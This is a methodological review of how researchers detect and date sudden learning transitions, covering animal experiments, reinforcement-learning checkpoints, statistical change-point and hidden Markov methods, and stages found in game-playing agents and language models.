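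Even in a single animal, behaviour can change abruptly while reward stays level. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave ten thirsty mice access to a dark maze for seven hours. The maze branched six times and had 64 dead ends, one of which contained a water port. The port released one drop when a mouse poked it, then nothing for 90 seconds. Nobody trained the mice, and they could return to their cage at any time.

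All ten mice found the water within 2,000 seconds. After about ten rewards, they could usually make the six correct choices needed to get efficiently from the entrance to the port. Rosenberg and colleagues also counted longer direct paths, in which a mouse passed through more than six junctions and reached the water without a wrong turn. These paths started elsewhere in the maze, so they indicated whether the mouse could find the water from there too. For comparison, the researchers counted equally long paths to three similar dead ends with no water.

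One mouse found the water port after 75 seconds in the maze. At 1,380 seconds, it began collecting water five times as often, but it still took long direct paths to the water no more often than to the empty dead ends. At 2,070 seconds, its long direct paths to the water suddenly became five times as frequent. Its rate of reward did not change then, so a plot of its rewards would have shown only the first change.

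The 90-second wait probably explains part of this, because it limits a mouse to 40 drops an hour however well it navigates. If a mouse learned to reach the port 10 seconds after it refilled instead of 30, the time between drops would fall from 120 seconds to 100, and it would collect only 20% more water. The same kind of change can be partly visible in another animal's reward curve. In one such mouse, the jump in long paths, at 2,580 seconds, coincided with a doubling of the reward rate.

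Rosenberg and colleagues found sudden changes in at least five of the ten mice and could date them to within about 200 seconds. The other mice improved more gradually. Averaging over the group would have hidden the sudden changes.

Some learning may happen before any reward arrives. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, studied mice in a reconfigurable three-dimensional labyrinth. The mice solved a complex route within a few rewards, and computer modelling suggested that they had already learned much of what they needed while exploring. A reward curve would have stayed at zero during that exploration.

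### Jumps that are not really there

Looking at individuals creates the opposite risk, because a gradual but noisy curve can appear to jump. Harris demonstrated this with rats that received a food pellet at the end of a 30-second sound or light. The rats had 20 trials a day for 18 days, and Harris counted how often each one put its head into the food tray during the signal. For 22 rats, he fitted a curve that could take the shape of a gradual rise or a sudden step. On average, responding took 129 trials to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level, though individual rats took from 7 to 357.

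Harris then applied Gallistel and colleagues' method for finding abrupt changes, which identified the trial at which each rat's response rate changed most clearly. When he lined up the rats' records at these trials and averaged them, responding jumped sharply from one trial to the next. But the same jump appeared when he ran the analysis on 22 simulated smooth learners with random variation added to their responses.

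The noise had a standard deviation of half the final response rate, so the difference between two consecutive trials typically varied by about 70% of that rate. Learning added an average of only 0.6% per trial during the main climb. A search for a large change therefore tends to pick a trial where chance produced one, and lining up the records at those trials preserves the chance differences instead of averaging them away. The same can happen when researchers align a reinforcement learning agent's runs at their steepest points. They can check for this by running the same analysis on simulated gradual learners with realistic noise, as Harris did.

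Comparing a sudden step with a gradual curve can also favour the step if the gradual curve is a poor choice. *Mice in a labyrinth* first compared a step with a quadratic curve, which rises faster and faster. The journal's reviewers objected, in comments published with the paper, that a quadratic curve was bound to fit badly because the refill time limits how often a mouse can drink. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve, which levels off and can be steep or shallow. Six of the ten mice still showed a very rapid rise, so this bias did not explain the result.

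Averaged and individual curves carry different risks. Estes and Maddox (2005) compared these risks in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, for researchers who use such curves to estimate a theory's parameters. It makes sense to examine both kinds of curve when studying abrupt changes, because a jump that depends on how the records were aligned should disappear when each run is plotted from the start of training.

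Gradual learning can produce even a real jump in one individual's behaviour, without a sudden insight. Reddy (2022), in *A reinforcement-based mechanism for discontinuous learning*, simulated reinforcement learning agents in the same maze as the mice. Each agent stored a value for every choice at every junction and adjusted these values in small steps, so knowledge of the water spread gradually backwards from the port. Yet the agents suddenly began to take long direct paths often. In about half the runs, Reddy could narrow the change down to fewer than three trials.

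Further simulations in a simpler branching maze showed why. The values spread mainly along the direct route, and when the values reached the starting point, the agent's success in following that route from start to finish jumped. On an open 6-by-6 grid, where many routes lead to the goal, the values spread more diffusely, and the same kind of agent improved smoothly.

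## How does a panel of behavioural measures date a transition?

Researchers date a transition by choosing a set of behavioural measures, running saved checkpoints through the same tests, and estimating when each measure changed. This should give one onset, with a margin of error, for each measure in each trained agent. Choices at each step can shift the date or make a slow change look sudden.

### Choosing what to measure

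The most basic measures for a moving agent describe its use of space. Distance from the starting point shows how far it goes, and occupancy entropy (the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all cells, where *p* is the share of time spent on each) shows how evenly it spreads its time. Entropy depends on how long the agent lives. An agent that dies after 1,000 timesteps has visited at most 1,000 cells, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. One that lives for 10,000 timesteps could cover all 9,216 cells of ForageWorld and reach 13.2 bits. An agent that only learns to survive longer may therefore appear to explore more evenly. Comparing the same stretch of every episode, such as the first 1,000 timesteps, removes this effect.

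Event rates measure how often the agent eats, drinks, makes a tool or meets a predator, and resource levels show how full it keeps its stores. Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged more than 30 variables at every timestep, including the distance to the nearest predator and whether the agent had a sword, so most of these rates can be calculated from their existing logs.

They also used a clustering program to sort the agents' movement into three types, based on step length and turning angle over seven timesteps, and studied how movement changes within an episode. Short-range movement was common near food, and mid-range movement often coincided with predators. If calculated at each checkpoint, the share of time an agent spends in long-range movement would also be a natural measure of the shift from fishing to travelling.

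Milestones record whether the agent achieved something at least once in an episode, while choice models show what its decisions depend on. The foraging study modelled patch choices with a regression that treated the moment 50 timesteps before each meal as the point of decision, and fitted one set of coefficients to five trained agents together. Following a preference through training would require a separate fit for each agent and checkpoint. The early estimates would probably be imprecise, because an agent that stays near its starting point rarely has to choose between patches.

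### Testing the checkpoints

Each checkpoint then plays a set of test episodes with its weights frozen, in arenas the agent did not see in training. Ideally, every checkpoint faces the same arenas. An arena with a lake near the centre probably suits a fishing agent, so if one checkpoint gets more of these arenas than the next, the difference can look like a change in policy. Repeating arenas is easy in many simulated worlds. In Crafter, the survival game that Craftax builds on, a single whole number determines everything random about the world, as Hafner (2021) explains in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*.

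The checkpoints should also come at fixed intervals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose the checkpoints that performed best in held-out arenas, which makes sense for studying competent agents but would distort a timeline, because a checkpoint that scored unusually well may not be typical of that part of training.

The number of test episodes limits how small a change the panel can detect. Suppose the share of episodes in which an agent makes a tool rises from 10% to 20%. With 100 episodes per checkpoint, the difference is only twice its standard error, so chance could occasionally produce it. With 400 episodes, the same difference is four times its standard error.

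Distances, percentages and bits are hard to compare on one plot, so researchers often convert each measure to a z-score by subtracting its average over training and dividing by its standard deviation. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this separately for each training run. The conversion removes information about size. If tool-making rises from 0% to 2% of episodes in one run and from 0% to 90% in another, with the same timing, the two z-score curves are identical. A measure that only fluctuates at random also covers the same vertical range as one that changes greatly. Z-scores are therefore useful for comparing dates, but readers need the original values to judge whether a change matters.

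### Combining measures into one score

Some researchers combine many measures into a single number, and the way they combine them can change the apparent date. Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. The success rate for each is the percentage of episodes in which the agent achieves it at least once. Hafner combines the rates as follows:

*S* = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ) ) − 1

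where *s*ᵢ is the success rate for achievement *i*, from 0 to 100. This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero does not reduce the whole score to zero.

If there were only two achievements, an agent that succeeded at one 50% of the time and never at the other would score √(51 × 1) − 1, or about 6. An agent that succeeded at each 25% of the time would score √(26 × 26) − 1 = 25. The average success rate is 25% for both. If an agent moved from the first pattern to the second during training, a plot of the average would stay flat while the Crafter score quadrupled.

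Hafner chose this formula to reward breadth. He considers it a meaningful improvement to collect a diamond 1% of the time instead of never, but not to collect wood 95% of the time instead of 90%. The diamonds would raise an agent's score from 10 to 10.35, while the extra wood would raise it to only 10.03. The choice of formula affects which algorithm looks better. PPO scored 4.6 and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, scored 4.3, but Rainbow had the higher average return (5.0 against 4.2, with standard deviations above 1). PPO occasionally collected coal and made stone tools, while Rainbow mostly learned to find food and water.

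The same formula can make steady progress look like an early jump. If one success rate rises steadily from 0% to 100%, the logarithm in the formula has made half its rise by the time the rate reaches 9%. Luck also has a large effect near zero, since one diamond found by luck in a test of 100 episodes counts as much as the improvement Hafner calls meaningful.

The published Crafter scores cannot date a transition, because Hafner pools each success rate over all the episodes in a training run of one million timesteps. Dating one requires separate rates for each checkpoint, and plotting the 22 rates individually is safer than relying on an average.

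### Four ways to date an onset

Suppose an agent's rate of tool-making rises along a smooth S-shaped curve, with the middle 80% of the rise falling between iterations 16,000 and 24,000. The simplest way to date this change is to set a threshold and report the first checkpoint that crosses it. Hu and colleagues dated when a network had learned its task this way, setting each threshold slightly below the best accuracy on that task, such as 90% for one and 97% for another. The threshold can also be set on the distance from a known strategy, as in the mouse-and-cheese study, or on the share of a language model's attempts that exploit a flaw in its reward.

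Dating a transition by a threshold assumes that the chosen level is meaningful. In the tool-making example, thresholds at 10%, 50% and 90% of the rise give onsets of 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000. Noise can also cause the first crossing to come too early. If noise has a 5% chance of pushing the measure over the threshold at each of nine checkpoints before the real change, the chance of at least one false crossing is 37%. Requiring two crossings in a row reduces this to about 2%. Both figures assume that the noise is independent across checkpoints.

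A second method fits an S-shaped curve to the whole series and reports its midpoint:

*y*(*t*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/*w*))

Here *a* and *b* are the levels before and after the change, *m* is the midpoint and *w* sets the width. The fitted *m* estimates when the change happened, and *w* estimates how abrupt it was, since the middle 80% of the rise takes about 4.4*w*. In the example, *m* is 20,000 and *w* is about 1,820. The method assumes one symmetrical change between two flat stretches. If the measure is still rising when training ends, *b* is uncertain, and so is *m*.

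A least-squares change point instead assumes that the measure jumps from one constant level to another. The method tries every place to split the series, replaces each part with its average, and chooses the split with the smallest total squared error. Suppose eight checkpoints give tool-making rates of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.2. Splitting them after the fourth gives a total squared error of 0.02, while splitting after the third gives about 0.6.

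This method returns a best split even if nothing jumped. For 22 evenly spaced points on a rising straight line, the best split is in the middle, and the two constant levels account for 75% of the variation. The line itself accounts for all of it, but without that comparison the split could be mistaken for a good fit.

A good way to check a method is to apply it to a change whose date is known. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two agents that had to communicate to reach a target, and altered the task at episode 20,000 (coincidentally the same number as in the foraging study). Their detector compared the latest ten returns with earlier ones and raised an alarm if their distributions differed.

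| Input to the detector | Runs in which it found the alteration | Average alarms before the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 2 of 6 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Returns averaged over 8 episodes | 6 of 6 | about 300 |
| Recent variability of the averaged returns | 6 of 6 | 8 to 11 |

The table combines two experiments of three runs each, one that changed the reward and one that changed the colours of the landmarks. Smoothing probably caused many of the early alarms, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight episodes and so are more alike than the detector's statistical test allows for. Some alarms may also reflect real learning, since the agents were still training. The new colours only slightly affected average return, and a measure of how well the agents understood each other's messages might have shown the change more clearly.

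The fourth method, a hidden Markov model, uses all the measures at once. Each checkpoint belongs to one of a few hidden states, and each state has its own typical values of the measures and pattern of variation around them. Between checkpoints, the run either stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A fitting algorithm finds the values and probabilities that best fit the data, and each checkpoint is then labelled with a likely state. A stage begins at the first checkpoint with a new label.

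More states always allow a closer fit, so researchers choose the number with a criterion that penalises complexity. Hu and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *k* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *n* is the number of observations and *L* is the probability the model assigns to the data. They chose the number of states with the lowest BIC on training runs they had held back from the fit.

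Hu and colleagues applied the method to networks in supervised training, with 40 seeds per task. Their 14 measures described the networks' weights, such as average size and spread, rather than behaviour. In one task, a small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised the training examples and only much later solved new ones. Runs with different seeds took different routes through the states, and the time a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variation in when it learned to solve new examples. The figure is high partly because a run that stays longer in the early states must reach the final one later.

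A boundary between states is not proof of an abrupt change. Image classifiers trained on a standard set of photographs learned smoothly, yet the state model still divided their training into a chain of states that all 40 runs passed through in the same order. In the addition task, the network memorised its training examples within a single state, even though its error on them dropped to nearly zero during that state. The states depend on the chosen measures, and measures of weights can miss a change that is obvious in performance.

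In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used the same 14 measures to compare language models trained on the same text in different orders. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by word frequency, by variety of verbs or by the age at which people typically learn the words. They fitted one state model to the runs from all the orders, so that a state meant the same thing in every run, and BIC favoured five states. Runs with different orders passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each.

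That result is weaker than it sounds, because their method favours shared states. Converting each run to z-scores removes differences in overall level between the orders, and the complexity penalty discourages a separate state that only a few runs would use. They also analysed states only in their smallest models, which have 14 million parameters.

A hidden Markov model needs a lot of data. With seven behavioural measures, each state requires 35 estimated values: seven averages and 28 variances and covariances. Five foraging agents with 22 checkpoints each would provide only 110 observations for estimating all the states. For a panel that small, dating the change in each measure separately is more practical and also shows whether the measures changed in a particular order.

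### How precise is the date of 20,000?

The foraging study's 22 or so logged points are 2,048 iterations apart. The ninth is at iteration 18,432 and the tenth at 20,480, so iteration 20,000 falls between them.

If a measure has its old value at the ninth point and its new value at the tenth, the change could have happened at any time between them. It could have taken one iteration or 2,000, and fitting an S-shaped curve to the points would not reveal which. "Around 20,000" could also describe a jump between the tenth and eleventh points, at 20,480 and 22,528, so the date is uncertain by about 4,100 iterations, or 9% of training.

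The study also cannot separate changes that fall within the same interval. Suppose an agent began to travel at iteration 18,600 and to make tools at 20,400. At the published spacing, both changes would appear at the same logged point, and readers could not tell which came first. The gap between them would be 118 million timesteps, or between about 4,000 and 40,000 episodes at the average lifespans possible in this study, which is plenty of time for one skill to lead to the other.

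The reported date is also fairly close to the middle of training. A least-squares change point would fall in the middle even if a measure rose steadily throughout. With 22 points, it would fall between iterations 22,528 and 24,576, two logging intervals after the one that contains 20,000. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not use this method, and their description of long periods of fishing does not suggest a steady rise. But anyone who reanalyses their data with a change-point method should compare the result with a straight-line fit.

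More frequent checkpoints would date a transition more precisely, and storing them is practical. A checkpoint of all 6.5 million weights at standard precision takes about 26 megabytes, so saving one every 64 iterations would produce about 715 checkpoints, or 19 gigabytes per run. A researcher would not need to test them all. After finding a change between two widely spaced checkpoints, they could test the one halfway between, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. Five such tests narrow an interval of 2,048 iterations to 64, provided the interval contains only one change and each test has enough episodes to give a clear result.

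Each agent should have its own date. Onsets of 19,000, 19,500, 20,000, 20,500 and 21,000 average 20,000, as do onsets of 10,000, 15,000, 20,000, 25,000 and 30,000, but only the first set suggests that the transition consistently happens near iteration 20,000.

To estimate the margin of error in one agent's onset date, a researcher can resample the test episodes recorded at each checkpoint, with replacement, and estimate the onset again. The spread of the estimates over a thousand repeats shows how much the date depends on which episodes were in the test. Measuring how much the date varies between seeds requires more training runs.

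### When several measures change together

Agreement among several measures is part of the evidence for a transition near iteration 20,000, but it is strong evidence only if the measures could have disagreed. Distance travelled and occupancy entropy are closely linked, so seeing both rise is little better than seeing one rise. For example, an agent that spreads its time evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 cells covers about 314 cells and has an entropy of 8.3 bits. If the radius doubles, the area quadruples and entropy rises by 2 bits.

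Unrelated measures sometimes change together by chance. If two independent onsets are equally likely to fall in any of 22 equal intervals, they share an interval 1 time in 22. Learning is often concentrated in part of a run, which makes such coincidences more likely. If both onsets must fall within the same 11 intervals, the chance doubles to 1 in 11.

Chance matches become more likely as more measures are included. With seven independent measures, the chance that at least two share an interval is 66%. The chance that four measures named in advance all share one is about 1 in 10,600, but only if the four are independent. The foraging agents' longer travel while exploring and longer travel while revisiting, for instance, probably reflect much the same behaviour.

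One way to test for such links is to look within a stage. If travel and entropy rise and fall together from one checkpoint to the next, even when neither changes much overall, they should count as roughly one measure. Another way is to compare seeds. If agents that start travelling late also start making tools late, the two onsets are linked, though one need not cause the other. Five seeds are too few to establish such a link with confidence.

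Interventions provide better evidence. A researcher could take a checkpoint from before the shift and place the agent beside the materials for a tool. If it makes one, it already had the skill and only lacked the opportunity, and the later jump in tool-making resulted from travel. If it doesn't, tool-making was probably a separate skill it had yet to learn.

### Jumps created by all-or-nothing measures

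A measure can also jump because of how it scores answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger language models. Its examples include adding long numbers, where an answer counts only if every digit is right. If a model gets each of *L* digits right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, its accuracy is about *p*^*L*.

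The same calculation applies to an agent that must complete a chain of steps. In Crafter, the agent needs wood to make a table, a table to make a wooden pickaxe, and a pickaxe to collect stone. The table below shows how steady improvement at each step affects the whole chain.

| Success at each step | Success at 5 steps in a row | Success at 10 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
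| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

Between the first and last rows, the success rate at each step less than doubles, while the success rate for the full ten-step chain increases more than 300-fold. A small test makes the change look even sharper, because it can miss a rare ability entirely. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a test of 100 episodes records no successes nine times out of ten.

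Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family of language models. Accuracy on multiplication and addition appeared to jump with model size, but the improvement looked smooth when they counted wrong digits instead. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps came from two all-or-nothing measures. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives it only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely.

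The second measure can jump when the model's probabilities barely change. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a 24% probability on a four-option question and splits the rest equally among the other three. It gets no credit, because each wrong answer is slightly more probable. At 26%, it gets full credit. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in all four probabilities, falls only from 0.77 to 0.73. When Schaeffer and colleagues used Brier scores for another family of models, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared.

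Critics have challenged both the new measures and the conclusion. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong digits is a poor test of arithmetic. A model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object to the strict definition of a jump in part of the BIG-Bench analysis, which required the range of scores to be more than 100 times the typical difference between one model and the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as a jump, because their ratio is only 8.5. The GPT-3 family also had only four sizes available, so it is hard to tell from those results whether the underlying improvement was smooth or abrupt.

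Other researchers have found jumps with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most relevant example here because it follows models through training instead of comparing finished models of different sizes. On two collections of multiple-choice questions, accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve once the model's training loss fell below a certain value, so the scoring method is an unlikely explanation for those changes. However, the results are plotted against loss, which usually falls more slowly as training goes on, so a change within a narrow range of loss could still take a long stretch of training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scores, but reports discontinuous changes in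 small models using continuous measures of what happens inside them.

A third view is that individual models do jump, but at unpredictable sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models of each size on addition, using different seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The split remained when they measured loss instead of exact answers. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models changed gradually, so the average rose more smoothly.

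When a panel is based on only a few seeds, agreement among them cannot rule out a second kind of agent. If 20% of agents would develop a certain strategy, there is a 33% chance that none of five agents does. If half would develop it, there is still a 6% chance that all five do or all five don't.

Averaging also helps to explain some conflicting evidence. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of language models in which results on 12 benchmarks changed only gradually with model size. If individual models jump at different sizes, their average would look gradual, as an average over seeds does.

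All-or-nothing scores can create jumps, but some jumps remain without them, so it makes sense for a panel to include both all-or-nothing and graded measures. A sudden rise in finished pickaxes is a real change in what an agent achieves, and it may matter a great deal for survival. To check whether learning was also sudden, a researcher can track each step's success rate among the episodes that reached it, or the probability that the policy assigns to making a pickaxe when the agent has the materials.

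In the foraging panel, distance from the start and food levels can change by small amounts, but the tool-making measure counts only complete tools. Its sharp increase near iteration 20,000 could therefore partly reflect steady progress in finding and collecting materials. The increase in travel is harder to explain this way.

### Choosing measures after seeing the change

The more measures a researcher checks, the more likely it is that some will change at the same time by chance. Suppose an agent's log contains 30 unrelated measures, each with one onset that is equally likely to fall in any of 22 intervals. About 70% of the time, at least one interval will contain four or more onsets. A researcher who reported only the measures in that interval would appear to have found a coordinated transition.

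The same problem arises when a researcher tries several thresholds, smoothing windows or starting points and keeps the combination that gives the sharpest change. This can happen without bad intentions, since it is natural to choose the plot that shows an interesting result most clearly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not say whether they chose their panel before or after seeing how the measures changed, but anybody studying foraging would probably include several of its measures, such as distance, food levels and exposure to predators.

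Researchers can guard against selective reporting by using some seeds to explore and the rest to test. With ten agents, they could examine five freely, then write down the measures, the dating method and the expected range of onsets before looking at the other five. If travel and tool-making also change between iterations 18,000 and 23,000 in all five new agents, selective reporting no longer plausibly explains the pattern. The original panel can still include measures that showed no change, since these help readers judge how broad the transition was.

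## What stages have been found in other agents?

Researchers have found stages in agents that play hide-and-seek, football, chess, Atari games and the puzzle game Sokoban. Some researchers tracked behaviour, as in the foraging study, while others examined the inside of the networks at successive checkpoints. Comparing the cases helps show what a stage depends on and whether a network changes internally before its behaviour does.

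### Strategies that answer an opponent

The hide-and-seek agents went through six strategies. An episode lasted 240 timesteps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena, which contained three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents could drag these objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Agents earned nothing for handling objects. Baker and colleagues give approximate dates for most of the strategies, counted in episodes of training:

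| Strategy | Team | First appears | What agents do with the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | Near the start | Little |
| Fort building | Hiders | 25 million | Move and lock many more boxes during preparation |
| Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million | Move ramps more once the game begins |
| Ramp defence | Hiders | 110 million | Lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million | Move boxes slightly more once the game begins |
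| Surf defence | Hiders | Later | Lock more boxes during preparation |

The time between strategies varied widely. The hiders learned to defend against the ramps within about 10 million episodes, probably because they had already learned to move and lock boxes and could do the same with a ramp. Box surfing took another 270 million episodes. The seekers had to bring a box to the locked ramps, climb onto it and ride it to the fort, which works only because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box it stands on. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

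The dates are only approximate. Baker and colleagues report that their default setup took 132.3 million episodes to reach ramp defence, but their timeline implies 110 million. They trained three seeds and plotted each one and the average, so readers can check whether the runs changed at similar times.

A researcher could not identify these strategies from the reward curves alone, and the hiders' reward kept falling even as they learned surf defence. No single object measure is enough either. Box surfing changed the seekers' strategy completely but increased box movement only slightly, so a researcher tracking only box movement could easily have missed it.

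### Basic skills before teamwork and openings

The first skills that simulated football players learn have more to do with their own bodies than with their opponents. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained humanoid players for two-a-side matches. Each player chose target positions for 56 joint movements every 30 milliseconds. The researchers divided training into three parts. The players first learned human-like movement from recordings of people, then practised four drills, such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played matches.

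The researchers imposed these three parts, so the move from one to the next is not evidence that a stage emerged through learning. The more informative change happened within the third part, which ran for 80 billion environment steps over six weeks. After six hours, the players could get up from 80% of their falls. During the first 1.5 billion steps, or about 24 hours, they learned to run faster and win the ball.

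Their teamwork got worse over the same period. Liu and colleagues measured division of labour as the share of time in which exactly one player on a team was within 2 metres of the ball. This share fell at first because both teammates chased the ball. It began to rise after about 1.5 billion steps and exceeded 0.85 by the end. The players also passed more often and over longer distances. A researcher who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen teamwork improve and missed the earlier decline.

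Liu and colleagues also tested what the players responded to. They moved one object to a random position and measured how much a player's action probabilities changed. In a separate test, they placed a player with the ball deep in its own half and a teammate on one wing, then recorded which way the first player kicked.

| Measure | Early in match training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as great | Less than 5 times |
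| Influence of the ball compared with an opponent | 700 times as great | About 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side | Below 50% | 60% |
| Division of labour | Falling | Above 0.85 |

The players' Elo rating against 13 fixed opponents rose as they learned, but it didn't show that they first crowded around the ball and then spread out. This turning point came less than 2% of the way through match training, so it could also be hard to see on a plot of the full six weeks.

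Over the course of the matches, an automatic procedure replaced weak players with copies of stronger ones. It also adjusted the weight each player's training gave to different rewards, including those for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the goal. The reward for approaching the ball may partly explain the early crowding, and later changes in the weights could have contributed to the shift towards teamwork.

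AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, first learns the value of the pieces. Its network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, and a search procedure uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed the network, without the search, over one million training steps.

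McGrath and colleagues used probes, simple formulas for predicting a fact about a position from the network's internal values. One probe might predict mobility, a score for how freely each side's pieces can move. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, checkpoint and layer of the network, usually on about 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others. Because they used the same positions for every checkpoint, any change in a probe's accuracy between checkpoints had to come from the network.

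For concepts measured on a continuous scale, they scored accuracy as

*r*² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The probe for the overall evaluation by Stockfish, a conventional chess program, scored very low early in training. Its score began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps and exceeded 0.75 by 64,000.

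McGrath and colleagues also tested which concepts best predicted the network's own estimate of who would win, and tracked its preferred opening moves. Together, the measurements give this sequence:

| Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 to 30,000 | The balance of pieces becomes a strong predictor of the network's estimates |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard openings |
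| Around 32,000 | Probes for many concepts begin to improve, and king safety, threats and mobility start to predict the estimates |
| Around 128,000 | The Stockfish probe levels off, and the pieces' relative values approach those in chess textbooks |
| Several hundred thousand | The network continues to refine its openings |

The network's openings changed particularly fast. For the first 25,000 steps, it spread its probability fairly evenly over the possible first moves. Then, within 10,000 steps, or 1% of training, it adopted one of the most popular, advancing the king's pawn two squares. Four standard replies to that move together started with 20% of the probability, as expected for four of 20 possible moves. Their share grew rapidly after step 25,000 and reached 80%.

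Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions from the games before seeing the measurements. He compared pairs of checkpoints, using 100 games for each pair. He thought the network valued pieces poorly in complicated positions at 16,000 steps but well at 32,000. By 64,000 steps, he thought it handled king safety better, and by 128,000 it was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

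Self-play results always average 50%, so they hide progress that matches between checkpoints can show. From a set of sharp, attacking openings, the network at 64,000 steps won 82% of its games against the version at 32,000, a difference of 365 Elo points. The next doubling of training, to 128,000 steps, added only 152 points from the same openings. At 100,000 steps, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth of its previous value, and this may partly explain the smaller gain.

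### What each stage depends on

Some of these stages would be of little use without an opponent. Hiders have no reason to lock away the ramps until seekers use them, and seekers have no reason to ride boxes while they can still reach the ramps. Getting up after a fall would help a football player even with no one else on the pitch. Coordinated play falls between these cases. The match reward did not directly encourage players to position themselves well for a pass, and Liu and colleagues attribute that skill to competitive pressure.

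Learning good openings probably depends on both an opponent and an earlier skill. A weak first move does little harm if neither side can exploit it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that once the network understands enough about piece values, a sensible opening starts to give a real advantage. The order in which the skills appeared fits this explanation but does not prove that one led to the other. A direct test would prevent the network from learning piece values and check whether it still discovered the openings.

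The football study comes closer to such a test because Liu and colleagues also trained players without the drills. In two of three experiments, these players moved by rolling on the floor. In the third, they ran, but controlled the ball by falling on it and hitting it with their hands. Other players had done the drills but were rewarded only for goals. They learned to score but could not get up after a fall. The results show that good play depended on the earlier training, but not which skills teamwork required.

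Liu and colleagues tried rewarding teamwork directly by adding rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out over the pitch. The resulting teams performed worse overall than the standard ones, and the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. The extra rewards may have competed with scoring, and they also gave the automatic procedure more weights to adjust.

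Changes to the training setup can remove stages or change when they appear. The hide-and-seek agents went through fewer stages when their arenas varied less. Training with much smaller batches of experience never converged, so those agents did not reliably reach ramp defence. In chess, AlphaZero switched to an updated network for generating games every 1,000 training steps, and McGrath and colleagues expect that a faster or slower schedule would change when openings emerge. The 25,000-step mark would therefore not necessarily apply to another chess program.

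Runs that change at similar times can still adopt different behaviours. McGrath and colleagues found that chess concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. But they also compared how four runs played the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening in which Black has two main replies of about equal merit. Two runs ended up giving one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly preferred the other reply. A panel that tracked only one reply would show a large change in some runs and almost none in others. Tracking the combined probability of both replies would show that every run had learned a sound defence.

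### Changes inside the network

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Selder, Fleig and colleagues, 2025) measures which parts of the input affect the output of agents playing Atari games, whereas chess probes measure what information a network contains. The method works backwards through the layers from the network's output, giving each pixel a share of responsibility for that output. An object's "attention" is the sum of its pixels' shares, averaged over a fixed set of 50 images.

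In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Selder and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Early in training, before the game score noticeably improved, the agents' attention shifted away from the bricks and the displayed score and towards the ball and paddle. The early pattern was similar in three other Atari games.

The algorithms later diverged in ways the game score did not show. PPO and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, both reached about 400 points in Breakout, but the PPO agents gave the bricks about 20% of their attention and the QR-DQN agents gave them 60%. When Selder and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents failed almost completely, while the PPO agents played about as well as before, so the attention measure had identified a real weakness. Changing the colours of the score display and wall had no measurable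 effect on either group.

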